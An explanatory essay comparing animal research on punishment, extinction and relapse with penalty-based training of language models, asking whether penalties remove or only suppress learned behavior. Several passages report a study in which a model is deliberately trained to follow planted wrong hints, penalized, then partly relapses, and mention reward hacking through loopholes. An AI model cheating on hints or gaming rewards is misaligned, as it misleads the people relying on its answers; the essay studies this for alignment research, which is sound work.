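# Punishment, extinction and whether penalties remove or only suppress learned motivations

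## What do punishment, extinction and penalty mean for animals and for trained networks?

Punishment and extinction are two ways a learned behavior declines. In punishment, the behavior starts to lead to something unpleasant or to the loss of something wanted. In extinction, the reward that used to follow the behavior stops coming. Psychologists have studied both in animals for more than a century and have found that the old behavior often comes back when circumstances change. Developers of artificial intelligence do something similar when they train a neural network with rewards and penalize unwanted outputs. Those outputs usually become rarer, but it is less clear whether the training removes what produced them or only suppresses it.

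In a typical animal experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, alcohol or cocaine in one box, then moves to a second box that looks and smells different. The lever there still delivers the reward, but some presses also bring a brief shock to the feet, and the rat soon presses far less. When it returns to the first box, it starts pressing again. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments of this design in which the lever delivers nothing during the final test, so the rat can't relearn the habit from new rewards and must draw on what it learned before the shocks. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) reports that pressing also returns in a third box, where the rat had received neither the original training nor the shocks.

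He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran a comparable test on a language model. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the 2,000 training questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher had vouched for it, and a sample answer that followed the hint. To measure cheating, they took the questions the model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often it switched to the hinted option when the hint was added. The rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% after the cheating training. Reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the hinted one then reduced it to 6.6%. Training the penalized model on 2,000 more cheating examples raised the rate to 36.3%. When the penalized model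 was instead trained on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, the rate rose to 12.4%.

That last rise is more interesting than the other because nothing in the reasoning examples taught the model to follow hints. But it is small, and 12.4% is still less than half the original model's rate. The model may have been returning to its ordinary behavior rather than to the cheating it had learned.

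### Reinforcement, punishment, extinction and avoidance

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence makes the behavior before it more frequent. In positive reinforcement, "positive" means only that something is added, such as a food pellet after a lever press. Negative reinforcement also makes a behavior more frequent, but by ending or preventing something unpleasant, as when a driver fastens the seat belt to silence the warning chime.

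Punishment, unlike reinforcement, makes a behavior less frequent. Like reinforcement, it has a positive form, in which the behavior brings something aversive such as a shock, and a negative form, in which the behavior takes away something wanted, as when a driver pays a fine.

Negative punishment is easy to confuse with extinction because a reward goes missing in both. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues distinguish them by whether the behavior affects the reward. A dog that gets a treat every minute unless it barks is undergoing negative punishment, because it would keep getting treats if it stayed quiet. A dog whose begging used to bring scraps from the table but no longer does is undergoing extinction, because it gets no scraps whatever it does. Marchant and colleagues stress that extinction takes place without the reward, whereas the shocked rat in the second box can still earn the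 reward and has to hold back in its presence.

Avoidance is behavior that persists because it prevents an aversive event, which makes it a case of negative reinforcement. It differs from punishment in how the response changes the probability of the aversive outcome, which is p(O | R) when the animal makes the response and p(O | no R) when it does not. If p(O | R) is larger, the arrangement punishes the response. If p(O | no R) is larger, the arrangement reinforces the response, and the animal learns to perform it to stay safe. If the two are equal, the animal can only learn to fear the place or the signals that precede the outcome. Avoidance also teaches a rat a specific response, whereas a rat punished for a response learns only not to make it and may groom, explore or sit still instead.

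People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment. *50 Differences That Make a Difference* (Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2017) puts the pair first in its list of psychological terms that writers mix up. One of its examples is a news story about a British soccer team whose players had to drive an ugly old car for a week after a poor showing. The headline called this negative reinforcement, but the team was almost certainly punishing its players. In machine learning, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for training that makes a model's wrong answers less likely, which a psychologist would class as punishment.

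Psychologists use the word "punishment" in two ways. In *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, Church (1963) found the procedure much easier to define than punishment itself, because an experimenter can arrange for a shock to follow each press, but a weak shock may change nothing. Edward Thorndike, whose early theory held that annoying consequences weaken a response, reported in 1932 that punishing a connection "weakened it little or not at all". His statement makes sense only if "punishing" refers to the procedure, regardless of its effect. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues reserve the term for events that do reduce the behavior. Punishment in this sense works by definition, and the open questions are how long the effect lasts and where it occurs.

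### How reward trains a network

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v), where z_v is its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. Because exp(z) is never zero, every token keeps some probability, however small. The model's policy is the set of these probabilities in every possible context.

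In training by reward, the model samples an answer from its current policy, and a program or a second model scores it. In the setting that Zhu and colleagues analyze, a checker gives +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and every token in the answer gets that same reward. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make some answers more probable and others less probable.

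Training makes an answer more or less likely depending on its advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline. He and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question. Suppose the model samples four answers, of which three are right and score +1 and one follows the hint and scores −1. The average is 0.5, so the right answers are 0.5 above it and the cheating answer is 1.5 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.87, gives advantages of roughly +0.58 and −1.73. The cheating answer's negative advantage makes it less likely next time.

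Suppose the cheating answer scores 0 instead of −1. The average becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. When an answer can receive only two grades, GRPO does not distinguish between withholding a reward and imposing a penalty, whereas a missing pellet and a shock are very different events for the rat. A penalty changes GRPO's arithmetic only when it alters the order or spacing of at least three grades, for example by ranking a cheating answer below an honest mistake.

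Subtracting the baseline can also cancel the penalty entirely. If all four sampled answers cheat, all four score −1, the average is −1, and every advantage is zero. Nothing then pushes the model away from cheating, even though every answer was penalized. A rat shocked on every press would have even more reason to stop. He and colleagues ran into this problem with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its cheating rate was 71.9% after the cheating lessons and 74.8% after GRPO. When they briefly trained the model on honest sample answers before GRPO, the method had differences in score to learn from, and the rate fell to 1.3%.

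A penalty term is an amount that developers subtract from the reward, or add to the quantity that training minimizes, when an unwanted behavior occurs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The study used a flat deduction whenever a detector caught the model exploiting the loophole. Hacking fell below 20%, and performance on the real task kept improving. Developers often add another penalty term that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference policy. That term discourages any change, including the change that the rest of the training is meant to produce.

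This training usually starts with a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. Training it further on narrower data or rewards is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can use rewards, as above, or sample answers for the model to imitate, which is how He and colleagues taught their model to cheat. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test remedies on it.

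### Behavior, ability and motivation

A behavior is what an animal or a model does, and it is all an observer sees directly. An animal or model can stop a behavior and still be able to perform it. A rat that has just eaten may not press a lever for food, but it still can, and it will when it is hungry.

The distinction matters because a behavior can disappear for the wrong reason. He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, a method that directly lowers the probability of the cheating answers the model had trained on. On Qwen3-4B it cut the cheating rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. It had stopped choosing the planted option because it had largely stopped giving usable answers to such questions. Animal researchers have a similar worry, because a rat that freezes in fear also stops pressing the lever. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues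 therefore recommend adding a second lever that never brings a shock. If the rat abandons both levers, general fear is the more likely explanation.

The third item, a learned motivation, is an influence on choice that comes from past reinforcement and pushes toward some outcome or action in the situations that activate it. This definition doesn't require feeling or desire, so it can apply to a network without settling whether a network wants anything. It fits some experiments better than others. The model of He and colleagues learned to cheat by imitating sample answers, without any reward for cheating, so it resembles the rat less closely than a model that has earned reward through a loophole.

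Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. According to CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the theory holds that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* extends the claim to artificial networks, where a shard would be a computation that steers behavior and becomes more likely to run again on similar inputs each time it leads to reward. If the theory is right, penalizing a behavior during training could make it rare in the contexts where it was penalized, while the shard behind it could still produce it in others.

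### Suppression and removal

A behavior is suppressed if it has stopped or become rare but what produced it remains and can produce it again. It is removed if what produced it is gone, so that the behavior could return only by being learned as if for the first time. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes extinction in animals as suppression in this sense, since the animal learns to inhibit the response in a particular context and does not unlearn it.

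| What happens next | If suppression | If removal |
|---|---|---|
| The context changes | The behavior can return at once, with no new reward for it | The behavior stays as rare as it was before the original training |
| Time passes | In an animal, the behavior may return without further training | The behavior does not return |
| Training resumes | The behavior comes back faster than it first developed, and unrelated training may also bring it back | Relearning takes about as long as the first learning, and unrelated training has no special effect |

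The middle row barely applies to networks. A stored model does not change between uses, so time alone cannot restore anything, although a prompt that mentions a later date might act as a change of context.

A lasting effect does not prove removal either. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that severe punishers can suppress a response completely and permanently. A rat that never presses the lever again may still retain the learned connection between the lever and food. If a behavior returns without new teaching, that is good evidence it was suppressed, but its continued absence supports removal only under the conditions tested. For networks, it can be hard even to say what separates removal from suppression.

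Removing only what the cheating lessons had taught GPT-OSS-20B should have returned its cheating rate to the original 26.1%, but the penalties lowered it to 6.6%. They must therefore have done more than undo those lessons, since the model now resisted hints it would once have followed. The first 2,000 cheating examples had raised the rate by 44 percentage points, and the 2,000 after the penalties raised it by 30. The model thus appears to have relearned no faster than it first learned, whereas we would expect faster relearning if the penalties had only suppressed the cheating. But the two rounds began from different levels, and the second had to overcome any resistance the penalties had built. A cleaner test would measure both models at several points and compare how many examples each needed to reach the same rate of cheating.

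## Does extinction erase what was learned?

One of the best-known theories of learning implies that extinction is removal. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to describe Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts an outcome such as a shock. Their rule represents the association between tone and shock as a single number, V, which changes after every trial:

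change in V = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction)

The outcome is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The total prediction is the sum of V over every signal present, which can include the box the animal is in. The prediction error is the outcome minus the total prediction.

Suppose a rat fully expects the shock, so that V is 1, and the tone now sounds without it. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first trial lowers V to 0.7 and the second to 0.49. After ten trials V is about 0.03, so under the theory the rat is nearly identical to one that has never heard the tone. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, sum up this prediction as "extinction is unlearning" and consider it the theory's main weakness.

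If the rule is right, a month of rest should not change the rat's fear, because V changes only on trials. Retraining should be almost as slow as the first training, since one new pairing raises V from 0.03 to 0.32 in the extinguished rat and from 0 to 0.30 in a rat that is new to the tone.

The return of fear in another box is harder to judge, because the rule adds up the values of all the cues present. Suppose extinction takes place in an unfamiliar box, and the rat learns about the box as fast as it learns about the tone. Each missing shock lowers both values equally, until the tone has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the box from 0 to −0.5. These values add up to zero, so the rat shows no fear, but half of the tone's association has survived. Fear of the tone could therefore return in another box without contradicting the rule, provided the extinction box had become a safety signal.

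### Spontaneous recovery

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. Pavlov knew of it, but its size varies a good deal. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) gave rats three pairings of a tone with a shock and, the next day, 24 tones without shocks. The rats froze, meaning they stayed immobile from fear, for an average of 24% of the time the tone was on during the last four extinction tones, and 28% when tested thirty days later. The difference was well within the uncertainty of the two figures.

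*Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) provides a clearer case. Rats could poke their noses into a hole or pull a handle, and only one of these actions earned a carbohydrate drink. Rescorla then reversed the payoffs. By the end of this second phase, 89% of these responses went to the newly rewarded action. After about ten days with neither device available, the share had dropped to 77%. Rescorla thought the original preference was probably returning, though he had no comparison group without the first training.

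Recovery of this kind is usually partial, so on its own it can't rule out that extinction weakens the old learning to some degree.

### Renewal

Renewal, the return of an extinguished response in a different place, is harder to reconcile with erasure. In *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Bouton and King (1983). Rats learned in box A that a tone was followed by a shock. One group then heard the tone without shocks in box A, another heard it without shocks in box B, and a third had no extinction. When all three groups were tested in box A, the first showed little fear, but the second was as frightened on the first trial as the group without extinction.

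Bouton and King also tested the other explanations. If fear of box A had been adding to fear of the tone, the tone should have frightened rats less when they first heard it in box B, but it frightened them just as much there. To find out whether box B had become a safety signal, the experimenters taught the rats to fear a light as well and then extinguished that fear in box B. If it had, rats that had already had extinction there should have lost their fear of the light sooner, but they did not.

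Researchers call this design ABA, after the places of training, extinction and test. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third box. In AAB renewal, training and extinction share a box and the test takes place in another. Both ABC and AAB test the animal outside the place where it received the rewards or shocks, so if the response comes back, leaving the extinction context must be enough to bring it back.

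For years, the evidence for renewal of operant behavior, which an animal performs for its consequences, was mostly limited to ABA renewal. Experimenters had found it in lever pressing for food, heroin, cocaine and alcohol, but three groups had looked for AAB renewal and failed to find it. A fourth group found preliminary signs of ABC renewal when rats pressed for sugar, but not when they pressed for alcohol. That group had not swapped the roles of the boxes between rats, so a lever that was easier to press in one box could have produced the result.

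Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) changed this view in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*. Their rats pressed a lever for food pellets, which came about every 30 seconds on average, and then had several sessions in which pressing earned nothing. They then tested each rat in the extinction box and in another box, with no food in either, and balanced the boxes' roles across rats. The counts below combine their four experiments.

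| Design | Training | Extinction | Test outside the extinction box | Rats that pressed more there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Box A | Box B | Box A | 48 of 48 |
| AAB | Box A | Box A | Box B | 43 of 48 |
| ABC | Box A | Box B | Box C | 15 of 16 |

In the experiment that compared two designs directly, pressing rose more than tenfold in the ABA group and by 67% in the AAB group. The rats had also pressed less when extinction began in a new box, so the original habit did not fully transfer, which may have lowered the AAB figure. Increasing the number of extinction sessions from 4 to 12 reduced pressing everywhere but did not detectably shrink the renewal effect.

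ABA renewal might still be strong because the rat remembers being fed in box A. To test this, Bouton and colleagues returned some rats to box A four times for every extinction session, with the lever withdrawn and no food. These visits should have weakened any link between the box and food, yet in the final test these rats pressed as much as rats that had not made the visits. Punished lever pressing also returns in the original box.

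### Reinstatement

Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the original reward or aversive event occurs again by itself. In their second experiment, Gershman and colleagues gave eight rats ordinary extinction and then, a day later, two shocks without the tone. Freezing during the tone rose from 13% at the end of extinction to 54% the day after the shocks.

This return of fear is large, but it is weaker evidence against erasure than renewal, because a shock can teach the rat something new. The shocked rats also froze before the tone began, so they had come to fear the box. The Rescorla-Wagner rule allows for this, since an unannounced shock raises the value of whatever else is present. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022), such shocks restore more fear when they occur in the test box. Bouton and colleagues also cite a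 1991 experiment in which time in the box without rewards reduced reinstatement of lever pressing, although the same kind of treatment had left renewal intact.

### Reacquisition and savings

Reacquisition is relearning after extinction, when the reward or aversive event again follows the cue or response. If relearning is faster than the original learning, the difference is called savings. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure for human memory in the nineteenth century, and it can reveal learning that no longer shows in behavior.

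In animals, the speed of relearning depends on what happened during extinction. Gershman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which animals relearned more slowly after Bouton and others gradually reduced their food reward over several sessions. Winstanley and others found that rats also relearned more slowly if extinction had included "near-misses", which are unrewarded trials on which a rat has strong reason to expect a reward.

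A likely reason is that a new reward works as a reminder. After ordinary extinction, in which rewards never come, a single reward is a strong sign that the old conditions are back. If extinction included occasional rewards or near-misses, relearning looks more like extinction, so a reward is a weaker reminder of the old behavior. Bouton and Swartzentruber reported in 1989 that relearning can be slow even after ordinary extinction. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that the original learning was removed, whether in rats or in the penalized language model that relearned to cheat no faster than it had first learned.

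Outside the laboratory, reacquisition can follow renewal within minutes. When a former smoker returns to a place where they used to smoke and lights a cigarette, the response has been renewed, and the nicotine then rewards it, which leads to reacquisition. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (2026) identifies both processes as critical contributors to relapse.

### Does the animal still know what the response earned?

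The recovery effects don't show what survives extinction. A rat might keep only a vague readiness to press, or it might still connect the lever with a particular food. Rescorla tested for the second possibility by making rats averse to one of the rewards after training. He repeatedly gave them that reward and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they refused it. If a rat then avoids the response that used to earn that reward, even when no response is rewarded during the test, it must still connect that response with the reward.

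In his third experiment, Rescorla trained 16 rats to press a lever and pull a chain. For half of them, pressing earned pellets and pulling earned sugar solution, and for the others the rewards were the other way round. For five days neither response earned anything. He then resumed training with the rewards swapped, so the rats had learned two rewards for each response, one before extinction and one after. If extinction had damaged the link between a response and its first reward, devaluing that reward should have reduced the response less than devaluing the second. The two treatments reduced responding to the same level.

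Spoiling a reward took ten days, however, and a damaged link might have recovered in that time. Rescorla used the nose poke and the handle to check for this. He reversed their payoffs during the second phase of training, so that any recovery of the older preference would show in the same test. The rats still favored the recently rewarded action, by 68% compared with 79% before the ten days. Recovery had started but was far from complete, so it is unlikely to explain why the link appeared to be at full strength. Rescorla conceded that the two kinds of learning might recover at different rates.

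Equal responding would also occur if spoiling a reward had no effect on behavior. A fourth experiment ruled this out for the general method, since rats made fewer of the responses that had earned the spoiled reward, whether that reward came early or late in training. But Rescorla replaced the early reward with another one there and did not use extinction. The evidence that learning survives extinction therefore also depends on his earlier experiments, which led him to the same conclusion.

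Human results are more mixed. They come from transfer tests, in which a cue that predicts a reward makes people work harder for that reward. In *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies* (2014), about 90% of participants learned that the extinguished cues now predicted nothing, yet the cues prompted them to choose tobacco or chocolate as strongly as before. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* (2025), participants saw two cues at once, one extinguished and one intact. They averaged about 16 responses for the reward paired with the intact cue and 10 for the reward paired with the extinguished one. Extinction reduced the cue's influence in this study, but the result doesn't show whether it weakened the association or only inhibited it.

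### Bouton's account: a second memory tied to its context

Mark Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second memory that interferes with the first. Training creates an excitatory association between the tone and the shock, so that the tone activates the memory of the shock. Extinction leaves this association in place and adds an inhibitory one between the same two events. The inhibitory association becomes active only when the tone occurs in the extinction context, whereas the excitatory one needs only the tone. Psychologists call this retroactive interference because later learning obstructs the expression of earlier learning.

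On this account, renewal occurs because moving the animal to another box removes one of the two inputs that inhibition requires. Bouton extends the account by treating time as part of the context. A month after extinction, the temporal context has changed, so the inhibition weakens and the response recovers. An unexpected shock can also bring the response back because it restores a feature of the original training. Resurgence, in which an old behavior returns once its replacement is no longer rewarded, may be another form of renewal.

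According to Nelson and colleagues, the order of learning explains why inhibition depends on context when the first association does not. Nelson found in 2002 that even an ordinary excitatory association becomes tied to its context if it is the second thing an animal learns about a signal. Animals appear to treat the first thing they learn as generally true and later contradictions as exceptions specific to a context.

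Researchers disagree about what an animal inhibits when operant behavior is extinguished. Rescorla (1993) extinguished one response while a light was on and another while a noise played. Each response was later weakest with the stimulus that had accompanied its extinction. The rats may have learned not to make that response in that situation, or they may have learned that the stimulus meant the response would not be rewarded. Bouton and colleagues point out that both explanations fit his results.

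It is also unclear whether one mechanism explains all the recovery effects. Lesion studies cited in *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* (2022) found that damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but spare reinstatement, while damage to the fornix, a connected fiber bundle, can abolish reinstatement but spare renewal and spontaneous recovery.

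### Latent causes

Gershman and colleagues regard defining context as the major difficulty for Bouton's account. Context could mean the box, the time, recent events or some combination of them, and it is not clear when an animal should treat a change as a new context. Latent-cause theory answers this by proposing that the animal assumes hidden causes generate what it observes and infers which cause is probably active. When the shocks stop abruptly, the animal infers a new cause and stores what it learns under that cause.

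A simplified calculation shows how the old memory escapes. Suppose that, before a trial, a rat gives an 80% probability to the old cause, under which a shock follows the tone 90% of the time. It gives the other 20% to a new cause, under which a shock follows only 5% of the time. The tone sounds and no shock comes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the old cause is now

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

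The rat then applies the Rescorla-Wagner correction to each cause's association, scaled by the probability that the cause was active. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a 30% probability that the old cause was active, the old association falls by 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.90, from 0.90 to 0.82. The original rule would have lowered it to 0.63. If causes tend to persist from one trial to the next, a second trial without a shock lowers the probability that the old cause is active to about 7%, so its association falls only to 0.80, and further extinction barely lowers it.

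The model of Gershman and colleagues explains spontaneous recovery through the passage of time. A past trial supports its cause in proportion to 1 divided by the time since that trial. If conditioning took place two days ago and extinction one day ago, a conditioning trial counts half as much as an extinction trial. Twenty-nine days later the ratio is 30 to 31, so the dangerous cause is almost as plausible as the safe one. Because the older cause always remains less plausible, the model predicts that recovery is never complete. Most findings agree, but Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few reports of seemingly complete recovery that their model cannot explain.

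Other models explain the return of fear without latent causes. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds an inhibition that decays with time. Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, simulate a fear circuit in which the link between cue and shock is stable, while the extinction memory is tied to its context and fades. The return of fear isn't enough to choose between these models, but all of them preserve much of the original learning.

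### Can gradual extinction change the old memory?

Latent-cause inference also implies that extinction could weaken the original association if it did not look like a new situation. Each prediction error would have to be large enough to cause learning but too small to suggest a new cause. Gershman and colleagues tried this in 2013 by making shocks gradually rarer. Of 24 tones, the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th ended in a shock. A "gradual reverse" group received the same number of shocks, but on the 1st, 6th, 10th, 13th and 15th tones, so the shocks became more frequent before they stopped.

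After two unannounced shocks, freezing rose from 26% to 32% in the gradual group, from 23% to 56% in the reverse group, and from 13% to 54% in the standard group. Because the gradual and reverse groups had received the same number of shocks during extinction, the order of those shocks must have mattered. The test of spontaneous recovery was less convincing. Thirty days after extinction, the gradual group froze 22% of the time and the standard group 28%. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one wrongly included rat and reported a difference that had been missed. The day after extinction, freezing had risen in the gradual and reverse groups but not in the standard group. The main result held, though gradual extinction had evidently been less effective at first.

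Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. After conditioning rats at 0.8 milliamps, they reduced the current to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 over three days before stopping the shocks. In their first experiment, rats treated this way showed less spontaneous recovery than rats given standard extinction. Presenting the same shocks in scrambled order did not protect against reinstatement, and going straight to the weakest shock did not protect against spontaneous recovery, so a steady decline seems necessary. However, the groups had only about eight rats each, and in three of the four experiments that tested both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, the benefit was statistically significant on only one test.

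Two further experiments showed a limit to the benefit of gradual extinction. When conditioning took place in one box and extinction in another, rats given gradual extinction recovered more fear than rats given standard extinction. The same reversal occurred, in tests of both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, when three weeks separated conditioning from extinction. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the change of place or time added to the prediction error and led the rats to form a separate memory despite the gradual procedure. If so, gradual extinction is least likely to help in the conditions typical of therapy, since people usually seek treatment for a fear long after they acquired it and in a different place.

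There is little human evidence. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues, 2015) reported that effect in 31 people, using blasts of air as the aversive event. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (2024) tested renewal and reacquisition, but fear had not fully extinguished in the gradual group, so there was no clean baseline for measuring its return.

In *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that the original latent-cause model, which inspired the experiment, could not reproduce the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. Their revised model can, but it needs several extra assumptions. One is that between sessions an animal settles on the single most likely explanation and forgets its uncertainty. The revised model predicts which group will freeze more, but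 not how much each will freeze.

### Retrieval before extinction

A second line of evidence for erasure comes from research on reconsolidation, the hypothesis that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again. In 2000, Nader and colleagues reminded rats of a tone they had learned to fear, then injected a drug that blocks protein synthesis into the amygdala, a brain region important for fear. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone. The same injection without the reminder had no such effect. Gershman and colleagues warn that such drugs have other effects, including killing cells and possibly silencing neural activity, so it is not certain that blocked storage caused the loss.

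Monfils and colleagues (2009) reported a similar result without drugs in rats, as did Schiller and colleagues (2010) in humans. They presented the feared signal once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then carried out ordinary extinction. Fear was lower in later tests than after extinction alone. This is puzzling because the first presentation is also a signal without a shock, so it differs from any other extinction trial only in the pause that follows it.

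Gershman and colleagues explain the effect of the pause with latent causes. One missing shock is weak evidence of a new situation, so the animal attributes the reminder to the old cause. During the pause, it keeps revising what it expects from that cause, and the old association weakens. When extinction starts, the missing shocks are less surprising, so the animal keeps attributing them to the old cause and the association weakens further. On this account, the memory does change, but through ordinary learning that requires no special unstable state.

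The effect has not proved reliable. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* (2020) tested 40 people who had learned to fear a place in virtual reality. Their fear, measured by how strongly they startled, recovered equally whether or not a reminder came before extinction. Because they feared a place rather than a single signal, the result limits how far the effect extends but does not directly contradict Schiller's.

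Old memories, like strong ones, resist change after retrieval. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020), mice that had feared a tone for a month spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena two hours before the reminder and extinction. They showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement afterwards. This looks more like removal than most results in the field, but the group tested for spontaneous recovery had only nine mice, and a memory that produces no fear in any of the three tests can still speed up relearning.

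## Does punishment erase a behavior or hold it down?

By 1932 Edward Thorndike had withdrawn his claim that punishment weakens learned connections because, as Church recounts, he had met many cases in which punishment did not weaken a response. He left his claim about reward almost unchanged. Both claims were part of his law of effect, which in its 1913 form held that a satisfying consequence strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and an annoying consequence weakens it. Enough punishment should then remove the learning by returning the connection to its strength before training. This fit the expectation that punishment changes what an animal has learned more deeply than extinction does, because the response now hurts instead of merely going unrewarded.

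Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, describes Thorndike's revised view, in which reward still acted directly on the connection but punishment acted only indirectly, by making behavior more variable. The evidence for this was narrow. Most of the studies used punishments that caused little or no pain, and often the experimenter only indicated that a response was wrong.

### Why punishment came to look temporary

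The best-known evidence comes from a 1938 experiment by B. F. Skinner, which Silva (2019) describes in detail in *Efeitos Permanentes versus Temporários da Punição*. Eight hungry rats learned to press a lever that delivered food about once every four minutes. The food then stopped for two two-hour sessions. For the first ten minutes of this period, the lever sprang back and slapped the paws of half the rats whenever they pressed it. These rats pressed less at first but later sped up, and by the end of the second session they had pressed it about as many times in total as the others.

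Skinner believed at the time that training builds up a reserve of responses, which extinction then uses up. On this view, the slaps had delayed the presses without reducing the reserve. He attributed the delay to an emotional reaction that interfered with pressing and soon wore off.

In a 1944 monograph, William Estes reported experiments that used an electric shock instead of the slap. In the first, eight of sixteen rats received shocks for pressing during part of the first extinction session. They too caught up with the unpunished rats, over three one-hour sessions. Psychologists often cite this result to show that the effect of punishment doesn't last, but Church points out that the shock was mild. Ten minutes of severe shocks reduced the total number of presses the rats made before they stopped, and an hour of severe shocks also made them stop sooner.

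In another of his experiments, one punished group ended up pressing more than the unpunished rats, but it had received five hours of rewarded training and they had received only one. The difference is therefore not strong evidence that the punishment had only postponed the presses. Punished rats with one hour of training recovered only until they matched the unpunished group.

In another experiment, Estes shocked rats about every 30 seconds, but never during or just after a press. They pressed about as little as rats that were shocked for pressing. In a separate experiment, he punished two groups for ten minutes, then put one group back in the boxes for two hours without levers. When he returned the levers, pressing still produced no food, but this group's pressing recovered much faster than the other's. During those two hours the rats had not pressed or earned food and had only spent time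 in the box without being shocked, so fear of the box must have been a good part of what had stopped them from pressing.

Estes later put the idea into a simple formula. Let c be the probability that an unpunished rat would respond on a given trial of extinction, and let a be the strength of the punished rat's expectation of shock, between 0 and 1. The punished rat then responds with probability

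c × (1 − a)

Punishment changes a but not c. Suppose c is 0.5 and a is 0.8, so the rat responds on 10% of trials. If the shocks stop and a falls to 0.1 while c falls to 0.4, the rat responds on 36% of trials, even though it has kept learning that the response earns nothing.

### Suppression that lasts

Stronger punishers had different effects. In work that Church reviews, Nathan Azrin and William Holz implanted electrodes in pigeons' backs, trained the birds to peck a key for food and then punished every peck. Shocks of about 10 volts had no effect, 80-volt shocks slowed the pecking, and slightly longer shocks of 130 volts stopped it completely. At moderate intensities, pigeons could return to their full rate after several sessions even though the shocks continued. When the shocks then ended, the birds sometimes pecked faster than before.

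Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) sorts the effects of shock on a punished response into four outcomes, which appear in turn as the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamps. The weakest shocks only act as a cue or arouse the animal, which may even respond more. Somewhat stronger shocks suppress the response temporarily, and it then recovers completely. After still stronger shocks, it recovers only partly. The strongest shocks stop the response, and it does not recover. Solomon objected to general claims that the effects of punishment are temporary or permanent, because an experimenter could produce either result at will.

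The effect of a shock depends on the animal's earlier experience as well as the shock's intensity. Rats that had first received weak shocks and then gradually stronger ones were much less affected by a 335-volt shock than rats that received it without preparation. The order of events also has a large effect. Solomon describes work in which cats shocked while eating could starve themselves, whereas cats that had learned to take a shock as the signal for food would start eating within seconds of it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that many punishment experiments partly reproduce this second arrangement by accident. The rat presses, feels the shock and only then collects its pellet, so the shock comes to predict food and becomes less aversive.

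Erling Boe and Russell Church tested the effect of punishment intensity in 1967. They trained 60 rats on Skinner's food schedule and then gave them nine one-hour sessions without food. For fifteen minutes of the first session, five groups received shocks of 35, 50, 75, 120 or 220 volts for pressing the lever, and a sixth group received none. The stronger the shock, the less the rats pressed during that period and the less they recovered afterwards. After nine sessions, the punished groups still had not made up the difference. Boe and Church concluded that Skinner and Estes had found recovery because their punishers were mild.

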